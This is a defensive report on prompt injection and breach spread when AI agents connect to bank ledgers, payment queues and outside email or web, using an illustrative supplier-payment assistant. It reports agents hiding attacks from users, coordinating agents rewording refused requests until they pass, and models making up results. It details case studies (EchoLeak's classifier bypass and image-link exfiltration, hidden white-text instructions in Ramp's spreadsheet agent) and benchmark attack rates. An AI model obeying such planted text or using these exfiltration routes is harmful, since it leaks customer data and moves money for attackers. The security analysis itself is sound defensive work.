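# Connecting large language models to outside networks and internal financial systems: how breaches spread and how to contain them

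## What connecting a language model to financial systems involves

A language model is trained on text and produces text, so on its own it cannot look up a balance or make a payment. Banks, insurers and other financial firms give it those abilities by connecting it to email and the web, and to their own ledgers, customer records and payment systems. The model can then include instructions for these systems in its text, and ordinary programs carry them out.

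A *tool* is a function the model can call, such as a database query, a web request or a payment draft. A *connector* is software that links the model to another system, usually with stored credentials so that nobody has to log in each time. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out steps with tools until it finishes a task. Financial authorities tend to stress agents' independence. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national authorities, describes agents as autonomous systems that plan, reason and pursue goals made up of several tasks.

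Every such connection gives outside text and software a possible route to systems they could not reach before. This report covers the weaknesses that a firm's own AI connections create, not attacks on banks by criminals using AI.

### How many firms use agents

The most detailed figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms online between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 52% reported that they were at least piloting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% past that stage. The share was 57% among financial-technology companies and 45% among traditional institutions. Almost all of that gap was in pilots, as 25% of financial-technology companies and 23% of traditional institutions had gone further.

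The 52% comes from firms that volunteered for the survey and rated themselves. The researchers warn that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to answer, which would raise the figure. The many small firms in the sample lowered it. More than a third of the sample had fewer than 50 employees, and 47% of these firms reported using agents, compared with 57% of the larger ones.

Surveys with a stricter test give lower numbers. Computer Weekly's *Two-thirds of finance firms use suppliers for AI agent development* reports that a survey of more than 1,000 respondents by the consultancy Capgemini found 10% of banks and insurers running agents at scale and 80% at the idea or pilot stage. The Cambridge researchers also cite the chip maker NVIDIA's finding that 21% of financial institutions have agents in production. The tests differ ("at scale", "in production" and "past the pilot stage"), but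 together the results suggest that between a tenth and a quarter of firms run agents beyond a trial. Even at these firms, agents can be a small part of AI use. Börsianer's *Banken* (2026) reports that Boston Consulting Group looked at 26 banks that are systemically important globally or in their home country, and found that agents made up no more than a tenth of all AI applications at 88% of them.

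Cost may slow banks' adoption of AI agents. *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* (Reuters, published by CNA, November 2026) reports McKinsey's estimate that spending on agents' use of models could reach 20% of total labour costs. It also reports that banks have become more selective about where they use agents.

All these percentages count firms that have agents, and don't show what the agents can read or change. The closest figure on access comes from an Accenture survey of Asia-Pacific banks, which Deccan Herald's *AI agents in banking* reported in March 2026. Only 23% of the banks governed their agents through a formal model covering access and the agent's whole lifecycle. The others mostly had no formal governance, left it to each business unit, or kept a central list with limited control.

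### The systems on either side

Three kinds of internal system matter most. The ledger is the firm's record of its debits and credits, from which it works out balances and accounts. The customer database holds names, addresses, account numbers and often copies of identity documents. The payment queue holds payments waiting to go out. Even read-only access to the customer database lets a program leak it, while write access to the payment queue lets a program move money.

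Email and the web are outside links where almost anyone can put text. The model itself is often an outside link too. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms used internal workflows built on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that another company trained. When such a model runs on the provider's computers, the firm sends the provider everything it gives the model, including internal records.

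The remaining outside link has changed the fastest. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data sources, so that developers don't have to write a different kind of connector for every pairing. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three components. The *host* is the application a person uses, and it holds the conversation with the model. A *server* is a program that offers tools, for instance for searching a database, and it can run on the same machine or somewhere on the internet. A *client* sits inside the host and connects to exactly one server. The project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits when it announced the current version of the standard in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One developer can download a kit many times, so this figure is better evidence of popularity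 than of how many firms have connected anything.

Under the standard, no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. But the host combines their results, so the model can be reading text from an internet server when it decides what to request from a server connected to the ledger. A March blog post from the same project, Model Context Protocol (2026), notes that users routinely combine tools from several servers and concludes that risk is a property of the session, not of any one server. A firm that approves each server separately has not yet assessed the risk of using them together.

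Financial firms already use systems that combine outside information with internal data. The FSB describes a large insurer that receives about 4,000 underwriting enquiries a month in emails containing client information. Software now reads each email and drafts a preliminary assessment for the underwriting team to review. This takes about 45 seconds, down from between one and three days. A global bank has piloted a platform that combines news feeds and research reports with internal knowledge bases to help staff write proposals for corporate clients. Another bank runs a fraud-detection agent on its core banking infrastructure. The agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts approve them.

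### An illustrative assistant

Agents also do payments work. In ABA Banking Journal's *From process efficiency to ‘digital employees’* (2025), the chief executive of the custody bank BNY says the bank has more than 100 "digital employees", some of which repair payment instructions that arrive without key details. Human staff review their work.

The example assistant is a hypothetical supplier-payment agent at a bank, similar in purpose to BNY's. Its details are not taken from any real bank's system and serve only to make the calculations concrete. It reads suppliers' invoices, checks them and prepares the payments. It takes in outside text from two sources and can use five internal systems.

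| System | What it holds | Access in the first design |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox (outside text) | Invoices, questions, notices of changed details | Read; the assistant can also send email |
| Web search (outside text) | Public web pages | Read |
| Document store | Contracts, purchase orders, old invoices | Read |
| Supplier file | Suppliers' names, contacts and bank details | Read and write |
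| Customer database | Records of the bank's own customers | Read |
| Ledger | The bank's debits and credits | Read |
| Payment queue | Payments waiting to go out | Read and write |

In this first design, a single account can read all five internal systems, write to the supplier file and the payment queue, and send email. It can read customer records even though a supplier-payment agent has little obvious use for them. This happens when developers give a new program one broad account and put off working out what access it needs. The design uses neither of the usual remedies, which are least privilege (granting only the access the current task requires) and segmentation (dividing the network into zones and controlling traffic between them).

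### One request, step by step

Suppose an accounts clerk asks the assistant to pay this morning's invoice from a stationery supplier if it matches the order. Over MCP, the request runs roughly as follows.

1. The host puts together the model's input: the developers' standing instructions, the clerk's task, and a list of tools. The host got the list by asking each server what it offers. Each entry has a name, normally a description in plain words, and the arguments that the tool expects.
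2. The model produces text. Here the text is a request for a tool call, consisting of the name of the mailbox tool and, as its argument, the name of the supplier. Nothing has happened yet in any other system.
3. Ordinary software makes the call. The client passes it to the mailbox server, which logs in with its stored credentials and fetches the email.
4. The result comes back as text, and the host adds it to the input. Whatever the sender wrote is now part of what the model reads.
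5. The model runs again on the longer input and produces its next request. It might look up the order in the document store, then the account number in the supplier file, then the ledger to see whether the bank has already paid. Each result makes the input longer.
6. The model requests a new entry in the payment queue, and the confirmation comes back as text like everything else. The model then produces an answer for the clerk instead of another request, and the loop ends.

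Errors also reach the model as text. If the assistant enters a date in the wrong format, the server returns a message that explains the error, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, recommends passing that message to the model so that the model can correct itself and try again. The text can also carry the link between one step and the next. The current version of the protocol has no sessions, so a server that needs to connect two calls returns an identifier, such as the number of a draft payment, and the model has to copy it into the later call.

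The specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them automatically. It also says that a person should always be able to deny a call. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a bank could follow the specification and still run the assistant with nobody able to deny its calls.

By the sixth step, the input is one stream of text. It contains the bank's own records and the words of the bank's developers, the clerk, whoever wrote the tool descriptions, and the supplier or somebody posing as the supplier.

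### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The old telephone network had this kind of problem. It carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that whistling stopped working after AT&T redesigned the switch and Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard, sent the commands over a separate channel.

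Databases had a similar flaw. In an SQL injection attack (SQL is the usual language for database queries), an attacker types part of a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fix this. The programmer writes the command in advance with a gap for the input, and the database engine treats the input as a value, never as a command.

Language models have no equivalent of the gap. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, puts this down to how the models work. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it estimates which token is likely to come next given all the tokens so far:

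P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The clerk's sentence and the supplier's email are both among the tokens t₁ to tₙ, and the model processes them in the same calculation. Developers can label the email as outside material and train the model to give such material less weight. This helps, but the labels are also tokens, and the training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email without preventing it from doing so. If the email contains an instruction to use a different bank account, the model may follow it as if the clerk had asked. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix it the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

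Malicious directions are harder to guard against because an agent cannot ignore every direction it comes across while working. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents need some of these directions. A tool description has to influence the model, or the model could not learn to use the tool. An agent asked to summarise one software issue may find that it depends on another, and do better work by summarising both. Similarly, an invoice may say "Please quote reference 4471", which the assistant should do. "We have changed banks, please use this account" has the same form, and it is sometimes true. Whether a direction is harmful depends on who wrote it and how much following it would change, and an agent cannot reliably tell who wrote it.

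Christodorescu and colleagues also explain why a model that usually resists attacks is a weak defense. Traditional security relies on components that behave the same way every time, whereas a model can give different outputs for the same input. The researchers give the example of a model that correctly refuses 99% of the time. If anyone can email the model, an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and attackers learn from their failures.

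David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its own. On this view, a successful injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools. In the example assistant's first design, one email could be enough to expose the customer database and the ledger, change a supplier's bank details, queue a payment, and email out the stolen records.

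## Map the connections and work out how far one breach reaches

The reach of a breach, which security teams often call the blast radius, is every system and record an intruder can get to from one compromised point. The example assistant is simple enough that its table of permissions shows most of this reach. A real bank's programs have far more links, many of which run through other programs, so someone has to map the links and follow them one by one.

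### Drawing the map

1. List every system, inside and outside the bank, with the kind of records it holds and roughly how many.
2. List every credential. These include passwords, keys, service accounts (which belong to programs instead of people) and access tokens, digital credentials that let software act within stated permissions, usually for a limited time. Note every place that holds a copy.
3. For each credential, look up the permitted actions in the settings of the system it opens. A program's documentation describes what the program normally does, but an intruder can do anything the settings allow.
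4. Draw all this as a directed graph, which is a set of points with arrows between them. An arrow from u to v means that whoever controls u can make use of v. Incoming email has an arrow to the model, because text in the email may steer it.
5. Mark the entry points. These are the places where an outsider can put text or code, and the suppliers that hold the bank's credentials.
6. From each entry point, follow the arrows until no new points turn up. Then total the records and actions at the points on the way.

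*Out on the GenAI Wild West*, a guide from the security consultancy ControlPlane, adds some less obvious items to the list. They include whether a tool's credentials cover one task or everything, which outside addresses the agent can contact, and whether it can reach the cloud provider's metadata service, where machines get their credentials.

In symbols, let V be the set of points and E the set of arrows. The reachable set of an entry point s is

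R(s) = {v ∈ V : E contains a path from s to v}

To find it, start with R₀ = {s} and apply this rule repeatedly:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : (u, v) ∈ E for some u ∈ Rₖ}

The procedure stops when a round adds nothing, which takes at most as many rounds as there are points.

Read access and write access to a system need separate points on the map because they give an intruder different ways to reach other systems. An intruder who can read the document store can use any password left in a document, while one who can write to it can plant text for another program to act on.

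R(s) is a worst case, since it treats every arrow as open. The model may well ignore a hostile instruction, but an attacker can keep trying, so it makes sense to assume the attack succeeds when working out the damage. The rule overstates the reach where an action needs two separate permissions, such as a payment that two people have to approve. Such an action should be added only once every permission it requires is in the set. Two simultaneous breaches can then reach actions that neither could reach alone.

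### What one invoice can reach

Let s be a hostile invoice in the example assistant's supplier mailbox. The first round adds the assistant, which reads the invoice. The second adds the assistant's account and web tool, and the third adds everything the account can access. A fourth round adds nothing.

So one invoice can reach all five internal systems, two of them with write access, and data can leave by email or web request. A web request can carry stolen text in the page address, which whoever runs the site can read in the server's log.

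The numbers of records below are as hypothetical as the assistant.

| Internal system | Records within reach | Can the intruder change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | 40,000 documents | No |
| Supplier file | 3,000 suppliers | Yes |
| Customer database | 800,000 customers | No |
| Ledger | 25 million entries | No |
| Payment queue | 600 payments | Yes |

These add up to about 25.8 million records, but the total is not very useful because ledger entries make up 97% of it. The 600 waiting payments barely affect the total, although they are probably the quickest way for an intruder to get money. It is better to count each kind of record separately, and to count read access separately from write access. The mailbox belongs in the count too, since it holds other suppliers' messages. Repeating the count after each design change, such as removing a permission or separating two networks,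 shows how much the change helped.

This map is still incomplete if other programs rely on the supplier file. Suppose the bank's monthly payment run reads account numbers from that file. The assistant has no connection to the payment run, but an intruder who uses the assistant to change a supplier's bank details redirects that supplier's money in the next run. The map should therefore include an arrow from "write to the supplier file" to "payment run".

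### Links that network diagrams omit

A network diagram shows machines and the traffic that firewalls allow between them, but not stored credentials. A key or token usually works from any machine that can contact the system it opens, so the map needs an arrow to that system from every place that holds a copy, such as a supplier's server, a configuration file, a backup, or a support ticket someone pasted it into. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that a breach at OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, may have exposed AI-provider keys belonging to 1.4% of its users. Each key links OpenCode to an account at another company.

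A shared account connects otherwise unrelated programs. If the supplier assistant and a customer-service chatbot log in through the same account, that account needs the permissions of both, and a breach of either program exposes everything the account can open. The system they log in to may be unable to distinguish their requests. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. ControlPlane lists shared credentials in configuration files and overly broad tool permissions among the frequent root causes of agent security failures.

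Agents that delegate work to each other add links too. Suppose the bank took away the assistant's access to the ledger and had it ask a separate ledger agent instead. The assistant would still have a path to the ledger through that agent. An arrow would also run back from the ledger agent to the assistant, because the ledger agent's reply would become part of the assistant's input.

A refusal by one agent does not reliably break such a path. ControlPlane describes a study in which researchers tried 13 attacks on five models in two agent frameworks. The systems refused in 41.5% of the 130 tests. Some of the other 58.5% may not have been successful attacks, because some models made up a plausible result instead of refusing. When one agent refused, the coordinating agent often reworded the request or split it into parts until something went through. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5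 Sonnet. These are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the connections between agents exist whichever model a firm uses.

An agent's memory can link one session to another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a hostile document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. The memory therefore needs its own point on the map, with arrows to later sessions.

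### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025 an intruder used credentials from Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, to take data from other companies' systems. Drift belongs to the sales-software firm Salesloft. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift to let visitors to its site get in touch. Drift also connected to its customers' internal systems, mainly Salesforce, an online service where firms keep customer records and support tickets. Some customers had also connected their Google Workspace email.

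These connections used OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise one program to use another without sharing their password with the first. That first program receives an access token, and often a refresh token that it can exchange for new access tokens. Drift's systems held these tokens for its customers, and anyone who copied the tokens could use the same connections.

Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the firm posts its security notices, gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned company it hired to investigate. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The intruder downloaded content from several repositories and added a guest user, then got into Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took customers' OAuth tokens.

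From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the breach, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged that the main aim was to collect more credentials. The intruder searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. The breach did not come from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and Google and Salesloft do not describe any manipulation of Drift's model. The intruder could use the model's connections without going through the model.

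Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of a breach of its Salesforce system. The intruder first logged in on 12 August and requested a list of the kinds of data there one second later. Over the following days, the intruder counted records, studied how support staff handled cases and looked up the limits on data requests. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide the copying. Cloudflare reconstructed the events from the remaining logs.

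Customers sometimes paste credentials into support messages. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens, which let programs use its services, in the stolen text. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. On a map, each token is an arrow from a support case to something it gives access to at Cloudflare. The intruder seems to have tried connections of this kind. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the intruder tested an invalid Cloudflare token that may have come from another Drift customer.

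Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The number actually affected may be lower, because the theft of a token does not prove that anyone used it. Cloudflare also reported that hundreds of companies were affected.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Cloudflare had lost its data three days earlier, and nobody told it about the breach until 23 August. Salesloft initially said that the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised.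 Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, with some connections to be restored later. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected systems with their own API keys had to revoke those themselves.

How far the breach reached depended on what each customer had connected. The intruder could get into a company's Google Workspace account only if that account had been specifically linked to Drift. The security firm Sophos (2025) used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, and said this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Separation also seems to have helped inside Salesloft. Mandiant verified that Salesloft's main application was technically separate from Drift, and found no evidence there of anything beyond limited reconnaissance.

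### Similar breaches in 2026

A breach at Klue, which sells market intelligence, followed much the same path in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) gives the account of Huntress, a security firm that lost sales data. The intruders got in on 11 June with an old credential from an abandoned prototype. They then changed Klue's code to collect the OAuth tokens that connected it to customers' accounts at Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services, and used stolen tokens to query customers' sales records. Poireault's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (2026) reports that at least five security firms confirmed they were affected.

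Klue reacted much faster than Salesloft. It identified unauthorised activity on 12 June (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*) and sent customers a general alert the next day. Customers still lost data. If an export takes about three minutes, as Cloudflare's did, even a response within a day can come too late. Klue also didn't say in the alert which customers were affected, and some Huntress staff received extortion emails three days later.

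In another 2026 breach, an intruder got into the cloud environment of Context.ai, an AI company, and probably took some of its users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai said the intruder appeared to have used one of them to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web-hosting company that was not a Context.ai customer (The Hacker News, 2026). According to a timeline by the security firm Trend Micro, the token opened a Vercel employee's account. From there the intruder moved into Vercel's internal systems and began listing customers' environment variables, which are program settings that often include credentials. A bank that compiled its list of connections from supplier contracts would miss a link like this, so it has to check which apps its own systems have authorised.

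People can also add connections after the map is finished. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026) reports that Microsoft sorted a year of attacks on Salesforce customers into three routes: stolen supplier tokens, badly configured guest access, and phone calls in which someone posing as IT support persuaded an employee to approve a malicious app. Permission to approve apps therefore belongs on the list of permitted actions. Stolen supplier tokens and approved malicious apps are both hard to spot afterwards, because their traffic looks like ordinary use.

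### Two quick tests

Drawing a full map takes time, and a firm may want to know sooner whether a design is dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a test with three parts:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it takes in untrusted content;
- it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data.

An agent that can read untrusted content, access private data and send data out can be led by a hostile instruction to leak that data. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises people who combine tools to avoid this combination entirely. Data can leave by routes that are easy to overlook, such as loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click. A single connector can also provide all three abilities. Willison's example is an MCP server for GitHub that could read public messages from anyone,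 read private code, and publish proposed changes that exposed that code.

The example assistant has the whole trifecta, but the test covers only data theft. If the bank removed the assistant's email and web access, the assistant would pass, yet an invoice already in the mailbox system could still lead it to change a supplier's bank details and queue a payment.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

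- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without a person approving its actions or some other reliable check. Even without email and web access, the example assistant would still have all three, because [C] includes making changes. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For instance, it could start with web access and no internal data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

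Meta cautions that the rule does not protect against excessive privileges or agents' own mistakes, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Requiring approval does not change how far a breach can reach, so if the accounts clerk approves everything, the invoice can do as much damage as before.

The rule is also easy to misapply when two agents share a store of text. Suppose one agent, with no access to sensitive systems, reads suppliers' emails and writes summaries to a shared folder. Another reads the folder and the ledger, and prepares payments. A hostile instruction in an email can survive in a summary, so the payment agent is processing untrustworthy input. The designers miss this if they count the folder as a trusted internal source, because each agent then appears to have only two properties. On the map, a path runs from the email through the folder to the payment queue.

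Neither test would have prevented the Drift breach. Both might well have flagged Drift, because it took text from anonymous visitors, replied to them and had access to customer records. But blocking visitors' text would not have helped, because the intruder never needed to send Drift a message. The tests also don't measure how much data a breach could expose, so an agent that can read ten customer records gets the same result as one that can read 800,000.

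## Assess the content that comes in from outside

The map of a breach shows what a hostile invoice could reach if the model followed the instructions in it. How likely that is depends on the model, the filters around it, and how many times an attacker can try. Before estimating that likelihood, a bank needs to know who can write the text that the assistant reads.

The example assistant takes in outside text directly from the supplier mailbox and web search. Its internal systems also contain text that outsiders wrote.

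| Where the assistant reads text | Outsiders who may have written it |
|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox | Anyone who has the address |
| Web search | Anyone who can publish or edit a page |
| Document store | Suppliers, in contracts and old invoices |
| Supplier file | Suppliers, in the names and contact details they gave |
| Customer database | Customers, in names, addresses and messages |
| Ledger and payment queue | Suppliers, in references that staff copied from invoices |

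A supplier's text is no more trustworthy after the bank has saved it, so it makes sense to sort text by who wrote it rather than where it is stored. The file format offers no protection either. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, notes that even a plain text file can carry an injection, as can an image or a recording if the model accepts them. A person reading the document may not notice the injection, because an attacker can write it in white on a white background or use characters that don't print.

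### From planted text to stolen data

An indirect prompt injection against the example assistant would go through five stages.

1. The attacker plants the text. This could be an invoice with a few extra lines, or an email that looks like normal business.
2. Software retrieves it. The text does nothing until the host adds it to the model's input, either because the clerk asks about that invoice or because a search turns it up. The delay can be long. Microsoft describes a hypothetical finance chief who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post and weeks later gets slanted advice from the assistant on which supplier to choose.
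3. The model's plan changes. Planted text often presents the attacker's job as something to finish before the user's, so the model does both.
4. The model requests a tool call, such as a change to a supplier's bank details. Ordinary software carries it out with the assistant's credentials, as it would for a legitimate request.
5. Data leaves, or something changes. The assistant could email records to the attacker or put them in a web address. There are slower routes too. If an outsider can tell whether the agent has called a certain tool, an injection can leak one bit of information with each call or absence of a call.

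The clerk may never notice the attack, because the model also writes the final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers nearly always had to hide what they had done. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. Planted text gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. Most agent software records tool calls, but the researchers consider these records too long and complex for people to check effectively.

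### EchoLeak: data theft by email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. It searches for material relevant to each question and adds what it finds to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, found that one email could make Copilot leak this material. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

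Microsoft screened the text with a classifier, a program trained to recognise injections. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the email's instructions to the employee who received it and not mentioning AI. The email was long and repeated its instructions under headings on common workplace subjects, such as leave and onboarding. Aim Labs did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but in its tests the search retrieved the email in response to questions on various subjects.

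The instructions led the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input and put it in the web address of an image. They also told it not to mention the email. Copilot normally removed outside links and images from its answers, but it missed those written with the address on a separate line, a less common option in Markdown, which is a simple notation for formatting text.

The employee's browser would try to load the image automatically, but one more barrier remained, because Copilot's web page allowed images only from listed domains and an attacker's server would not be on the list. However, the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address it received. The browser therefore contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address.

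Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot did not need a tool for sending messages, because the browser sent out the data while displaying Copilot's answer. Even if the bank removed the example assistant's email and web tools, data could still leave if the clerk's screen loaded images from the assistant's answers. The map therefore needs an arrow from the assistant to whatever displays its output.

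EchoLeak was demonstrated, but there is no known case of its use for theft. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3 and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and disclosure followed on 11 June. It also reports that Copilot now strips incoming outside content of embedded images and links whose addresses are given on a separate line. This blocks one way of sending data out, but a model can still follow instructions in an email.

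Researchers disagree about how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection being turned into a working method of stealing data from a production AI system. Willison sees it as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot attack that also began with an email, but the user had to click a link before any data left. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Since EchoLeak, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* has recorded another command-injection flaw in Copilot, which let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Microsoft says it has fully fixed this flaw too.

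### Ramp's Sheets AI: a leak through a formula

The second case involves financial data. Ramp sells software for managing company spending, and its Sheets AI agent edits spreadsheets. The security firm PromptArmor reports in *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* that the agent could, without asking the user, insert a formula that contacted an outside server.

A user imports a table of industry growth statistics from outside into a workbook that holds a confidential financial model. The table contains instructions in white text on a white background. When the user asks the agent to compare the company's growth with the industry's, the agent follows the hidden instructions. It collects figures from the financial model and inserts a formula that loads an image from a web address containing those figures. The spreadsheet requests the image as soon as the formula is in place, and the figures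 appear in the attacker's server log.

This was also a demonstration. PromptArmor ran both the attack and the server, and it reports no theft from a Ramp customer. It told Ramp about the flaw on 19 February 2026 and followed up twice before Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March. Ramp attributed the delay to a change in its system for receiving such reports. It said two days later that it had resolved the issue, though PromptArmor's account does not explain how.

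PromptArmor had found nearly the same weakness in Anthropic's Claude for Excel. That product did ask users to approve edits, but the approval prompt did not show the malicious formula. Anthropic added a red warning that displays the full formula whenever the formula could cause outside traffic. In a similar demonstration on ChatGPT for Google Sheets, PromptArmor got the assistant to run an outside script even though the user had switched off automatic edits. An approval setting can therefore fail if it doesn't cover every action an agent can take.

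Aim Security and PromptArmor sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. But Microsoft and Ramp fixed the flaws the security firms reported, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

### The AgentDojo banking tests

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often injections succeed, which two demonstrations cannot show. It uses simulated workplaces in which an agent does ordinary tasks while reading text that an attacker has planted. One simulates a bank account, with invented data and 11 tools.

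The banking suite has 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal gives 16 × 9 = 144 test cases. With the other three suites, which cover office work, Slack messages and travel, the first version had 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now over 900.

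After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated account. Many other tests ask a second language model to judge the result, but an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge as well. AgentDojo reports three measures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks;
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
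- targeted attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

In the first results, from 2024, every model completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a program to detect injections reduced this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably in part because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it.

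AgentDojo's original data-theft tests covered only information stored where the attacker could plant text, such as a security code in an email. A bank also has to worry about everything else the agent reads during its task. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested this risk on the same 16 banking tasks, using four attacks that asked the agent to email out personal details such as an account balance, an address or a password. They tested six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 (70B) and Llama 4 (17B).

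For most models, the attacks succeeded about 20% of the time. Llama 4 was the most vulnerable, at 40%. The share of tasks that most models completed also fell by 15 to 50 percentage points under attack. An attack can therefore disrupt a bank's work without stealing anything, for example by leaving genuine invoices unpaid.

The attack's success rate varied widely with the kind of data requested. Requests for only a password failed every time against every model except Llama 4. Requests for other details but not the password succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers think safety training had made the models much less likely to disclose passwords than balances and addresses, which a bank also has to keep confidential.

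The team then added 32 banking tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. Attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average. Tasks that involved looking up account information or changing security settings were more vulnerable than those that made payments. The lower risk for payments is only mildly reassuring for the example assistant, because it has to look up account details before it can prepare a payment.

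### Results from 2026

The models in those two studies are all old. The newest figures come mainly from system cards, in which developers report tests of their own models. The table below draws on Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, a VentureBeat report on the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The Claude figures are from tests without added safeguards, in which the models reasoned at length before acting.

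| Model | What the agent was doing | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Using a web browser | 31.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Using a web browser | 29.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Using a web browser | 3.70% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Using a web browser | 0.93% | Anthropic |
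| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | Processing outside content | 2.94% to 3.77% | TechRepublic |

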